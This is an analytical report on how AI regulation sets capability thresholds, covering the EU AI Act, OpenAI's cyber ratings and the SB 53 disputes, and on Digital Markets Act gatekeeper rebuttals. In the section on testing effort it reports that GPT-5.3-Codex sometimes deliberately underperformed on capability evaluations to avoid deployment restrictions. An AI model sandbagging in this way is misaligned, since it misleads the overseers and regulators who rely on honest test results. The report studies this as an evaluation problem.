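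A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated models small and focuses attention on the newest ones, whose abilities people understand least. But it could release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen once ten better models exist, even though the model is no safer than before. An absolute threshold would keep that model in the tier, but the tier would grow every year, and someone would have to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous.

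### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes applying the relative definition by combining results from several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published this outside proposal, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

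They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Because some benchmarks are harder than others, they first put the results on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by a measure of how much the models' results varied.

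They then applied principal components analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most. If models that are good at science also tend to be good at programming, one such sum can capture much of the difference between them. Here the first component accounted for 69% of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. Converted back to ordinary benchmark results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it gives every benchmark a weight. A model's score is the sum of its weighted results minus 5.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scores 6.23 − 5.25, or about 0.98:

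| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| Total | | | 6.23 |

The last step is to set the cut-off. The regulator chooses a reference model it considers borderline, and every model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which puts the cut-off at 0.99 when the weights are not rounded. Nine of the 33 models reach that level, but only two would if OpenAI's o1-preview were the reference. Principal components analysis can rank the models, but it cannot show where the most advanced group ends, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority.

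Compute and capability thresholds can classify models in opposite ways, so that a compute threshold includes a weaker model and misses a stronger one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6PD formula, well above the AI Act's threshold, but the model scored 0.52, below the GPT-4o cut-off. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's threshold, but scored 1.83.

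Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest limiting the cost of testing by stopping early when a model is clearly too weak. A model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and neither would one below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software or machine-learning tasks. The percentages are illustrative, and the worked example includes no agent tests.

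The ranking changed little when benchmarks were removed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when any one benchmark was dropped and between 0.80 and 0.88 when any two were. But a legal threshold depends on the order of the few models near the cut-off, and an average over all 33 gives little information about those. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three questions, would have put it over.

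The data also contain errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed at 73% on MATH-level-5, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57%, which is hardly credible. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real version would need to be far more rigorous. They also acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the combined score means, and its components can shift as the sample of models and benchmarks changes.

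A provider would have a reason to do badly on these tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same benchmarks. They also propose that if the regulator gets a better result than the provider by the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. The regulator could also keep some test questions secret.

Under either rule, benchmarks could not trigger duties before training, when there is no model to test. Forecasts could partly fill that gap. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, a task force of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice has discussed a forecasting requirement with the Commission. Providers would estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached.

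### Adding safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for the Joint Research Centre. The framework would combine the general capability score with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack. It uses both because a model with excellent general abilities may do little harm, and a model behind the frontier may be unusually good at one dangerous task.

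Every general-purpose model would first take the cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a minimum level, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding tests for particular risks. The rest would generally be exempt from further testing.

This sequence undercuts part of the case for the second trigger. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to catch models that are dangerous despite modest general ability, but a modest model that is strong in biology could fail the first screen and never be tested on biology. The framework also leaves unclear whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. The tier would be larger if one were enough.

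Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow, and some use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

Safety benchmarks also raise a problem that general tests mostly avoid, because a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question could count as evidence of low risk. A provider could then leave the tier by training its model to refuse, even though refusal training is one of the safeguards the tier exists to secure, and users can often get around it. When OpenAI assesses biological capability, it avoids this problem by counting a refusal as a success at the task.

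### Choosing the tests and trying hard enough

OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability contains no number, so the company has to choose tests to stand in for it. For GPT-5.3-Codex it used three:

- capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text;
- CVE-Bench, which asks it to exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications;
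- OpenAI's own Cyber Range, which simulates attacks of many steps on a network.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three evaluations. The company regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the definition of High refers to hardened targets, and the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of such targets.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had missed the rating because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and the older model 87%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The gap was wider on the Cyber Range, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one solved 8. Four of those scenarios were new. On the other 11 alone, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 91% instead of 80%, so whether it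 met a fixed pass mark of 85% would have depended on which scenarios OpenAI included.

Outside tests were less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 72% of attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% and 80%, but the comparison is inexact because Irregular ran the models with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the realistic multi-stage attacks in a separate set of tests.

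The result also depends on how much effort testers put in. On the Cyber Range, a scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), compared with 10% with a single attempt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, which a one-hour test would have missed.

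Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave up too early or that it underperformed deliberately. A high score is easier to interpret, provided the answers were not in the model's training data.

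### Who decides, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI wrote the cyber threshold, chose the tests and made the final decision through its leadership and an internal Safety Advisory Group. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, and describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

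OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition of High cyber capability, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The dispute that followed was about which safeguards the rating required.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which gives a company's own thresholds legal force in the state. Within days of OpenAI's release of a model in February 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking that rule. Nolan (2026) sets out both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released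 the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

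OpenAI's explanation depends on a second capability threshold, which was less developed than the first. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. It rated the model High for cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out, yet it withheld the safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Under the standard it used for cyber capability, OpenAI would have needed to show that the model lacked such autonomy to withhold the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

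The complaint has had no publicly reported outcome. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that a model crossed a capability threshold. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

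The case shows that legally requiring a developer to follow its own framework settles little when the framework is vague. A court would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote, then decide whether a model had an ability that OpenAI says it cannot yet measure well. A dispute over a compute threshold can also involve uncertain estimates, but both sides would be estimating the same quantity.

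### How companies revise their thresholds

OpenAI's clarification narrowed the circumstances in which its safeguards apply, and the company published it in the system card for the model in dispute. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, has pointed out that SB 53 lets a company change its framework as needed, as long as it does not violate the framework or lie about it. The Midas Project would therefore have had little to complain about if OpenAI had amended the sentence in its framework before the release.

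Companies can also change what a threshold means in practice by changing the tests behind it. According to OpenAI's system card, the company introduced the Cyber Range in April 2025 and rebuilt its capture-the-flag set that July, removing tasks that were trivial or failed to test meaningful abilities. It added Cyber Range scenarios with three later releases. These changes mostly made the tests harder, which is sensible as models improve. But making a test harder while keeping the same pass mark also raises the ability a model needs to count as High.

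In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU's code of practice requires providers to assess the same four risks, so the company's categories now follow a public standard, although OpenAI still defines the tiers itself.

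By mid-September, OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 and noted that OpenAI does not assess loss of control under the older framework. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident of its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

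This second complaint is easier to judge than the first, because anyone can check whether a company has published a tier that it promised to assign, whereas whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy is a scientific question. The case could still depend on whether the framework required OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assign them internally. A regulator that relies on company thresholds will find it easier to enforce commitments to record and publish a decision than commitments that depend on a model's capability.

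### How tests wear out

Even a well-chosen test loses its value once the best models approach full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated, and replace it, when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025, and they recommended SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, as one of the agent tests. But according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the answer checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

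AI models' scores on a capability test can rise sharply within months. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. At the time, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

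If a legislature had set a capability threshold at 50% on this test in March, it would have covered no model at first and at least two within eight months. A threshold of 75% would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra on one setup but not the other, so the law would have had to specify the software around the model as well as the score. The test would still count as unsaturated under the rule Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, because fewer than three models have come within a point of the maximum.

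When a regulator replaces an outdated test, the new combined score is not comparable with the old one, so the regulator must retest the reference model and any others near the cut-off. A developer planning a year-long project also cannot know which tests will apply when its model is ready.

### An outside test of a company's rating

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has provided a rare outside check on a company's capability rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both Astra models did original security research to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost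 was $168.

The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The test used a hardened target, which OpenAI's own simulated networks lacked in February. But there were no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result is good evidence of a large jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the models could do against a company that was monitoring its network.

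It also tested a rating that OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, at least where a higher rating brings stricter safeguards. A regulator needs outside tests more when a company rates its model below a threshold, because that rating exempts the company from the extra duties.

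## Rebutting a designation under the Digital Markets Act

A provider whose model is above the AI Act's compute threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has similar wording, and since 2023 companies have used it to try to keep at least 15 services out of that law. The European Commission accepted their arguments for 12 services but rejected them for ByteDance's TikTok and for Meta's Messenger and Marketplace. Both companies went to court, and judges have had to decide how strong a rebuttal must be.

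### The three conditions and their numbers

To be a gatekeeper, a provider of "core platform services" must meet all three conditions in Article 3(1). The term covers the kinds of service the Act regulates, such as social networks, messaging services, browsers and app stores. Under Article 3(2), a provider is presumed to meet each condition if it reaches the financial or user figures set for that condition.

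| Condition | Figures that presume it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway for businesses to reach consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
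| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user numbers in each of the last three years |

The durability threshold is the user threshold applied over a longer period. A social network that has had 100 million users for a decade meets it, and so does one that passed 45 million three years ago and whose position is still insecure.

A company can contest designation in its notification to the Commission. Article 3(5) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the company does not satisfy the conditions for designation because of the circumstances in which the service operates. The Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption and designate the company within the usual 45 working days. If the arguments meet that standard, it may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within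 five months. The Commission has also accepted some arguments outright. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the ByteDance appeal, gives Samsung's browser as an example.

Under Recital 23 of the Act, a company's arguments must "directly relate to the quantitative criteria", for example by showing how far the service exceeds the user thresholds, for how many years it has done so, or how important it is compared with other services of its kind. *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), the EU General Court's ruling on Meta's case, treats these only as examples, but requires evidence aimed concretely and specifically at one of the three presumptions. The recital also rules out arguments about market definition or economic efficiency, so it does not help a company to show that consumers benefit from its conduct.

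### Why ByteDance lost in the General Court

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not dispute that it met the thresholds but argued that it satisfied none of the three underlying conditions for designation. The Commission rejected its arguments without a market investigation and designated ByteDance on 5 September 2023. In November, ByteDance asked the General Court, which hears most initial challenges to Commission decisions, to annul the designation.

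ByteDance also asked the court to suspend the designation while the case continued. *TikTok's attempt to stall DMA antitrust rules rejected by EU court* reports that a judge refused in February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown urgency. Companies designated in September 2023 had until 7 March 2024 to comply, so ByteDance had to meet a gatekeeper's duties before any court had ruled on whether it was a gatekeeper.

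The General Court dismissed ByteDance's case on 17 July 2024, after an expedited procedure of eight months. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), summarises the General Court's response to each of ByteDance's arguments.

ByteDance had met the financial threshold through its market value. It argued that this value came mainly from its business in China, and that its low turnover in the EU showed that it had little impact there. The court held that a high market value combined with many European users reflected the company's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. This reasoning is hard to fault, because the Act offers market value as an alternative to turnover, and that alternative would have little effect if a company could avoid designation just by showing low turnover.

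ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway. The company said it had no ecosystem (a family of connected services that keeps users with one company) and did not benefit from network effects (where a service becomes more useful as more people join) or from features that lock users in. It also said that many TikTok users used other social networks too (multi-homing), and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. The court replied that TikTok had grown very quickly since its European launch in 2018 and had reached half the size of each of those rivals. It added that TikTok's users were unusually engaged and that young people spent more time on it than on other networks.

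Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger whose position others had successfully contested. Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok's main features and grown rapidly. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since consolidated its position and even strengthened it after Reels and Shorts appeared.

The court relied on the same growth to show that TikTok was a gateway and that its position was durable. Growth is good evidence of reach but more ambiguous evidence of durability, because if a newcomer can reach half of Facebook's size within a few years, users are willing to move and could move again. The finding that TikTok kept growing despite two well-funded imitators is more persuasive evidence of durability, because those rivals were trying to take its users away.

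The court also found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but none that affected the outcome. It approved the Commission's standard of proof, under which a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in doubt.

### The appeal and the Advocate General's opinion

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 26 September 2024 (Agence Europe, *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*). The Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges for important cases, heard it on 12 May 2026 (The Next Web, *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*, 2026). The appeal was the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach that court.

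Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, reports that ByteDance said it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it. The company argued that raising doubts or presenting prima facie evidence (evidence that is sufficient unless contradicted) should have been enough to make the Commission open a market investigation. The Commission could still have designated TikTok after that investigation. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much a company must prove to obtain a full examination, as well as whether TikTok is a gatekeeper.

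On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an independent adviser to the court, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. Schrepel (2026), a competition law scholar, explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the court asked Biondi to consider only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal and a request from the Commission to uphold the result for different reasons. Biondi gave no opinion on three other parts of ByteDance's case. The opinion does not bind the judges, and the court had not given judgment when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

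Biondi kept the test of a high degree of plausibility, explaining that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and free of obvious flaws. He called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in its reasoning on the standard "unfortunate". As Schrepel reads the opinion, this test is stricter than the one ByteDance wanted, but less strict than the near-certainty that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the Act seemed to require.

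According to Biondi, a company must also submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. The two-month deadline for notifying leaves little time to commission a survey in 27 countries. In practice, companies can start earlier. Meta met the Commission at least six times before it notified in July 2023, and answered at least seven requests for information. But a company that finds a flaw in its evidence after filing may be unable to fix it, even in court. The General Court refused to consider one of Meta's documents on Messenger because Meta had not given it to the Commission first.

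Biondi was more favourable to companies on how the Commission must handle a strong rebuttal. Article 3(5) provides that the Commission "may" open a market investigation when a company's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. Biondi reads this to mean that the Commission cannot reject such arguments without investigating. Four months earlier, in Meta's case, the General Court had read "may" as letting the Commission choose whether to investigate. The difference did not affect Meta, because the court found that its arguments were too weak to meet the "manifestly" threshold. If the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's reading, the Commission will have to investigate before rejecting a strong rebuttal, but it can still accept one without an investigation, as it did for Samsung.

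### The rebuttals that worked

Companies have often won despite the strict standard. The Commission has accepted rebuttals for services from Alphabet, Apple, ByteDance, Microsoft, Samsung and X.

| Service | Result | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted without an investigation | September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation | February 2024 |
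| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted without an investigation | May 2024 |
| X (the social network) | Accepted after an investigation | October 2024 |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Accepted without an investigation | February 2026 |
| TikTok, Messenger, Marketplace | Rejected without an investigation | September 2023 |

The successful arguments concerned the gateway condition. These companies showed that a particular service mattered less to businesses than its user numbers implied. None succeeded by showing that the company itself was too small or too poor to matter in the EU.

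The way email works mattered for Gmail and Outlook.com because a business can write to their users from any email provider. Google therefore does not control access to Gmail users in the way a closed messaging service controls access to its users. The General Court relied on this difference when it addressed Meta's comparison of Messenger with email.

The threshold counts users in absolute numbers, but a company can argue in rebuttal that its service is small relative to rivals. This was the usual argument in other cases. Edge comes installed on Windows, so it can pass 45 million users even if most people do most of their browsing in Chrome. Microsoft made a similar case for Bing, which is far smaller than Google Search. The Commission pointed to Apple Maps' relatively low use in the EU and Apple Ads' very limited scale in online advertising.

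A competitor can challenge the Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal, but Opera's attempt failed. The Norwegian browser company argued that Windows users must go through Edge to download any other browser, so Edge controls access to its rivals even if people use it only once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). On 2 September 2026, the General Court held that the Commission had not erred in accepting Microsoft's arguments. The court has now upheld the Commission's rejection of one rebuttal and its acceptance of another, which makes the Commission's initial decision especially important.

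### Why Meta's evidence on Messenger failed

Meta's arguments for Messenger resembled some of the successful ones. It told the Commission that Messenger carried no more than 5% of communications between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, and that businesses mainly used telephone and email. It added that 73% of online messaging users used more than one service.

The General Court found problems with both figures. Meta had calculated the 5% by a method from competition law without explaining why it was relevant to the presumption. The 73% covered only Germany in a single year and did not measure how much time people spent on each service. Someone who opens Messenger every hour and Signal once a month counts as multi-homing, but a business still needs Messenger to reach that person.

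Other evidence supported designating Messenger. It was the second most widely used communication app, after WhatsApp, in the countries covered by a report from European telecoms regulators. It also had far more business users than the threshold of 10,000, and Meta sold advertisements that led people into Messenger conversations with companies.

Meta also complained of unequal treatment, because the Commission had accepted similar arguments for iMessage and Samsung's browser. The court replied that the Commission must assess each service individually, and that Meta had not shown the services were in comparable situations. This is reasonable as law, but it makes earlier decisions a poor guide for the next company, so a numerical threshold loses much of its predictability once a rebuttal begins.

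### How Marketplace left the list

Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods, lost its designation because Meta changed the service. Many businesses sold through personal profiles, so the Commission had used an internal Meta category, the "power seller", as a proxy for business users. A power seller had posted at least 28 listings in at least one month of the year and had at least 80% of its listings in one category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

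On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in any one category, and to five in categories such as vehicles and property. Under these limits, nobody could be a power seller, because a user with 28 listings could have at most 20 in one category, or 71%, below the required 80%.

The Commission designated Marketplace anyway. It argued that it could look only at the previous three financial years, and that a business could still post 20 listings a month, or 240 a year. On 3 June 2026, the General Court annulled this part of the decision. It held that the three-year period applies to the user numbers, but that the Commission must classify the service on the facts at the time of designation. It also held that, because the Commission had chosen the power-seller proxy itself, it had to explain why Marketplace still served businesses when the proxy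 no longer identified any.

On Marketplace, the court found a legal error and inadequate reasons, but did not decide whether a properly reasoned designation would have been lawful. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* (2026), went further, saying the judgment confirmed that Marketplace "should not have been designated in the first place".

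By then the ruling had little practical effect. Meta had made further changes in December 2023 and January 2024, and in April 2025 the Commission ended Marketplace's designation because its business users had fallen below 10,000. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson also expected the ruling to have limited impact.

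The episode shows how a company can change the quantity a law measures. If the businesses left, Marketplace stopped being a gateway and the duties lost their purpose. If some stayed but posted fewer listings, the count of business users fell faster than Marketplace's importance as a gateway. The Commission's argument about 240 listings a year suggests that it suspected this in 2023 but had not gathered the evidence to show it.

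### Apple's case and what remains open

Apple mainly disputed how its services should be divided. It runs versions of the App Store for different devices, and counting each version separately would have split the user numbers. On 8 July 2026, the General Court held that the versions form a single service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The court upheld the designation of the App Store and iOS, and ruled Apple's actions over iMessage inadmissible. The Commission had already decided not to designate iMessage.

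Apple and Meta could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. After the June judgment, Meta said it was considering its options on Messenger. The ByteDance ruling will matter to any appeal because the General Court took its standard of proof in Meta's case from the ByteDance judgment.

### Does the standard catch challengers?

Courthouse News reports that at the May hearing, ByteDance's lawyers argued that a law meant for entrenched technology companies was also being applied to fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act, because the law exists to restrain platforms before they become too powerful to control.

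Article 3(1) of the Act supports the Commission. It covers a company that will foreseeably have an entrenched position in the near future, so being a challenger today is not a complete defence. But the Commission did not show in its reply that TikTok's position was about to become entrenched. The reply is a judgment about whether it is worse to impose duties on a company that rivals would have kept in check anyway or to wait until rivals no longer can.

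Schrepel criticises how hard it is to correct the first of those mistakes. He compares the DMA with Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position. Under Article 102, the authority must prove its case and analyse the company's evidence, and the company can bring new evidence to court. Under the DMA as Biondi reads it, the company bears the burden of proof, must meet a higher standard and must produce all its evidence at the start. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He attributes the contrast with Article 102 to the Act's design, not to an error by Biondi.

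That design has a sound purpose. Article 102 cases can take many years, and if any plausible doubt could defeat the presumption, it would bring back the delay it was meant to remove. Designation is also less final than a finding of abuse, since the Commission can lift it if the facts change, as it did for Marketplace.

Still, the results partly support ByteDance's complaint. Successful rebuttals usually argue that a service is small compared with its rivals, which has worked well for the weaker products of very large companies, such as Bing and Apple Maps. A fast-growing challenger cannot use this argument for long, and ByteDance could make it for TikTok Ads but not for TikTok.

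A lower bar for opening an investigation would have been a modest remedy. The investigations into Microsoft's services, iMessage and X each took about five months. ByteDance has been in litigation since November 2023 and has had to comply since March 2024. The extra work would have fallen on the Commission, which designated 22 services in its first round and could have been asked to investigate many of them at once.

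## Exempting a model that is over the AI Act's line

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) procedure under which ByteDance lost has fixed deadlines and allows for a full investigation. Article 52 of the AI Act, which covers a company's request to keep its model out of the systemic-risk tier, provides for neither. It shares much of its wording with Article 3(5) of the DMA but is far shorter.

### From notification to reassessment

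Under the European Commission's current text of Article 52, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training ends. The legislature's reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that providers allocate computing resources in advance. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

A provider that wants an exemption must include its arguments in the notification. It files the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The arguments must demonstrate that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". If they don't, the Commission must reject them, and the model is still treated as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.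 In its 2025 guidelines on the scope of the obligations, the Commission promises to send the provider a draft before any rejection, hear its response, give it access to the file and explain the decision.

If the Commission accepts the provider's case for exemption, the model leaves the tier provisionally. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

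Article 52(5) lets a provider ask for reassessment six months after a designation, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. But this right covers only models the Commission designated by an individual decision under Article 52(4). A provider whose model entered the tier by crossing 10^25 FLOP has no such right, even after the Commission rejects its arguments.

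A model can stop meeting the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities once competitors overtake it, yet Article 52 gives its provider no procedure for leaving the systemic-risk tier. The Commission could agree to reassess the model, but the article does not oblige it to.

### Duties while the request is pending

Asking for an exemption does not suspend the tier's duties. The European Commission applies them as soon as the model meets the condition in Article 51. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider of its decision.

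Suppose a training run will use 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. The provider notifies the Commission just before the run starts, and the model passes 10^25 FLOP on day 50. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on day 40, the provider never has to meet the duties. If it accepts them on day 120, the provider has had to assess and mitigate systemic risks and secure the model for 70 days. The Commission's guidelines do not allow for an acceptance to apply from the start, though a provider could object that a model without high-impact capabilities was never in the tier.

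The Digital Markets Act gives gatekeepers more time to comply than the AI Act gives model providers. A company has six months after the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, or about ten months after it meets the thresholds, once notification and designation are included. The AI Act's stricter timing makes sense for a model that someone could steal during training, but it also makes an exemption less valuable, because by the time the Commission replies, the provider may have done most of the work it hoped to avoid.

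### Article 52 beside Article 3(5)

| Point | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Two months after meeting the thresholds | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or the provider learns that it will |
| When to argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| Burden | On the company, which needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The same |
| Exceptionality | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
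| Source of the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| What the company must show | That it does not satisfy the three gatekeeper conditions | That the model does not present systemic risks |
| First screening | Arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | None in the Act |
| Fuller examination | Market investigation | None |
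| Deadline for an answer | 45 working days, or about five months more with an investigation | None |
| Later review | At any time, on request or on the Commission's initiative, if the facts have changed; a general review at least every three years | On request after six months, for individually designated models only |

Meta used the DMA's broader right of review to end Marketplace's designation after its number of business users fell. An AI provider whose model had fallen behind its competitors could not rely on an equivalent provision.

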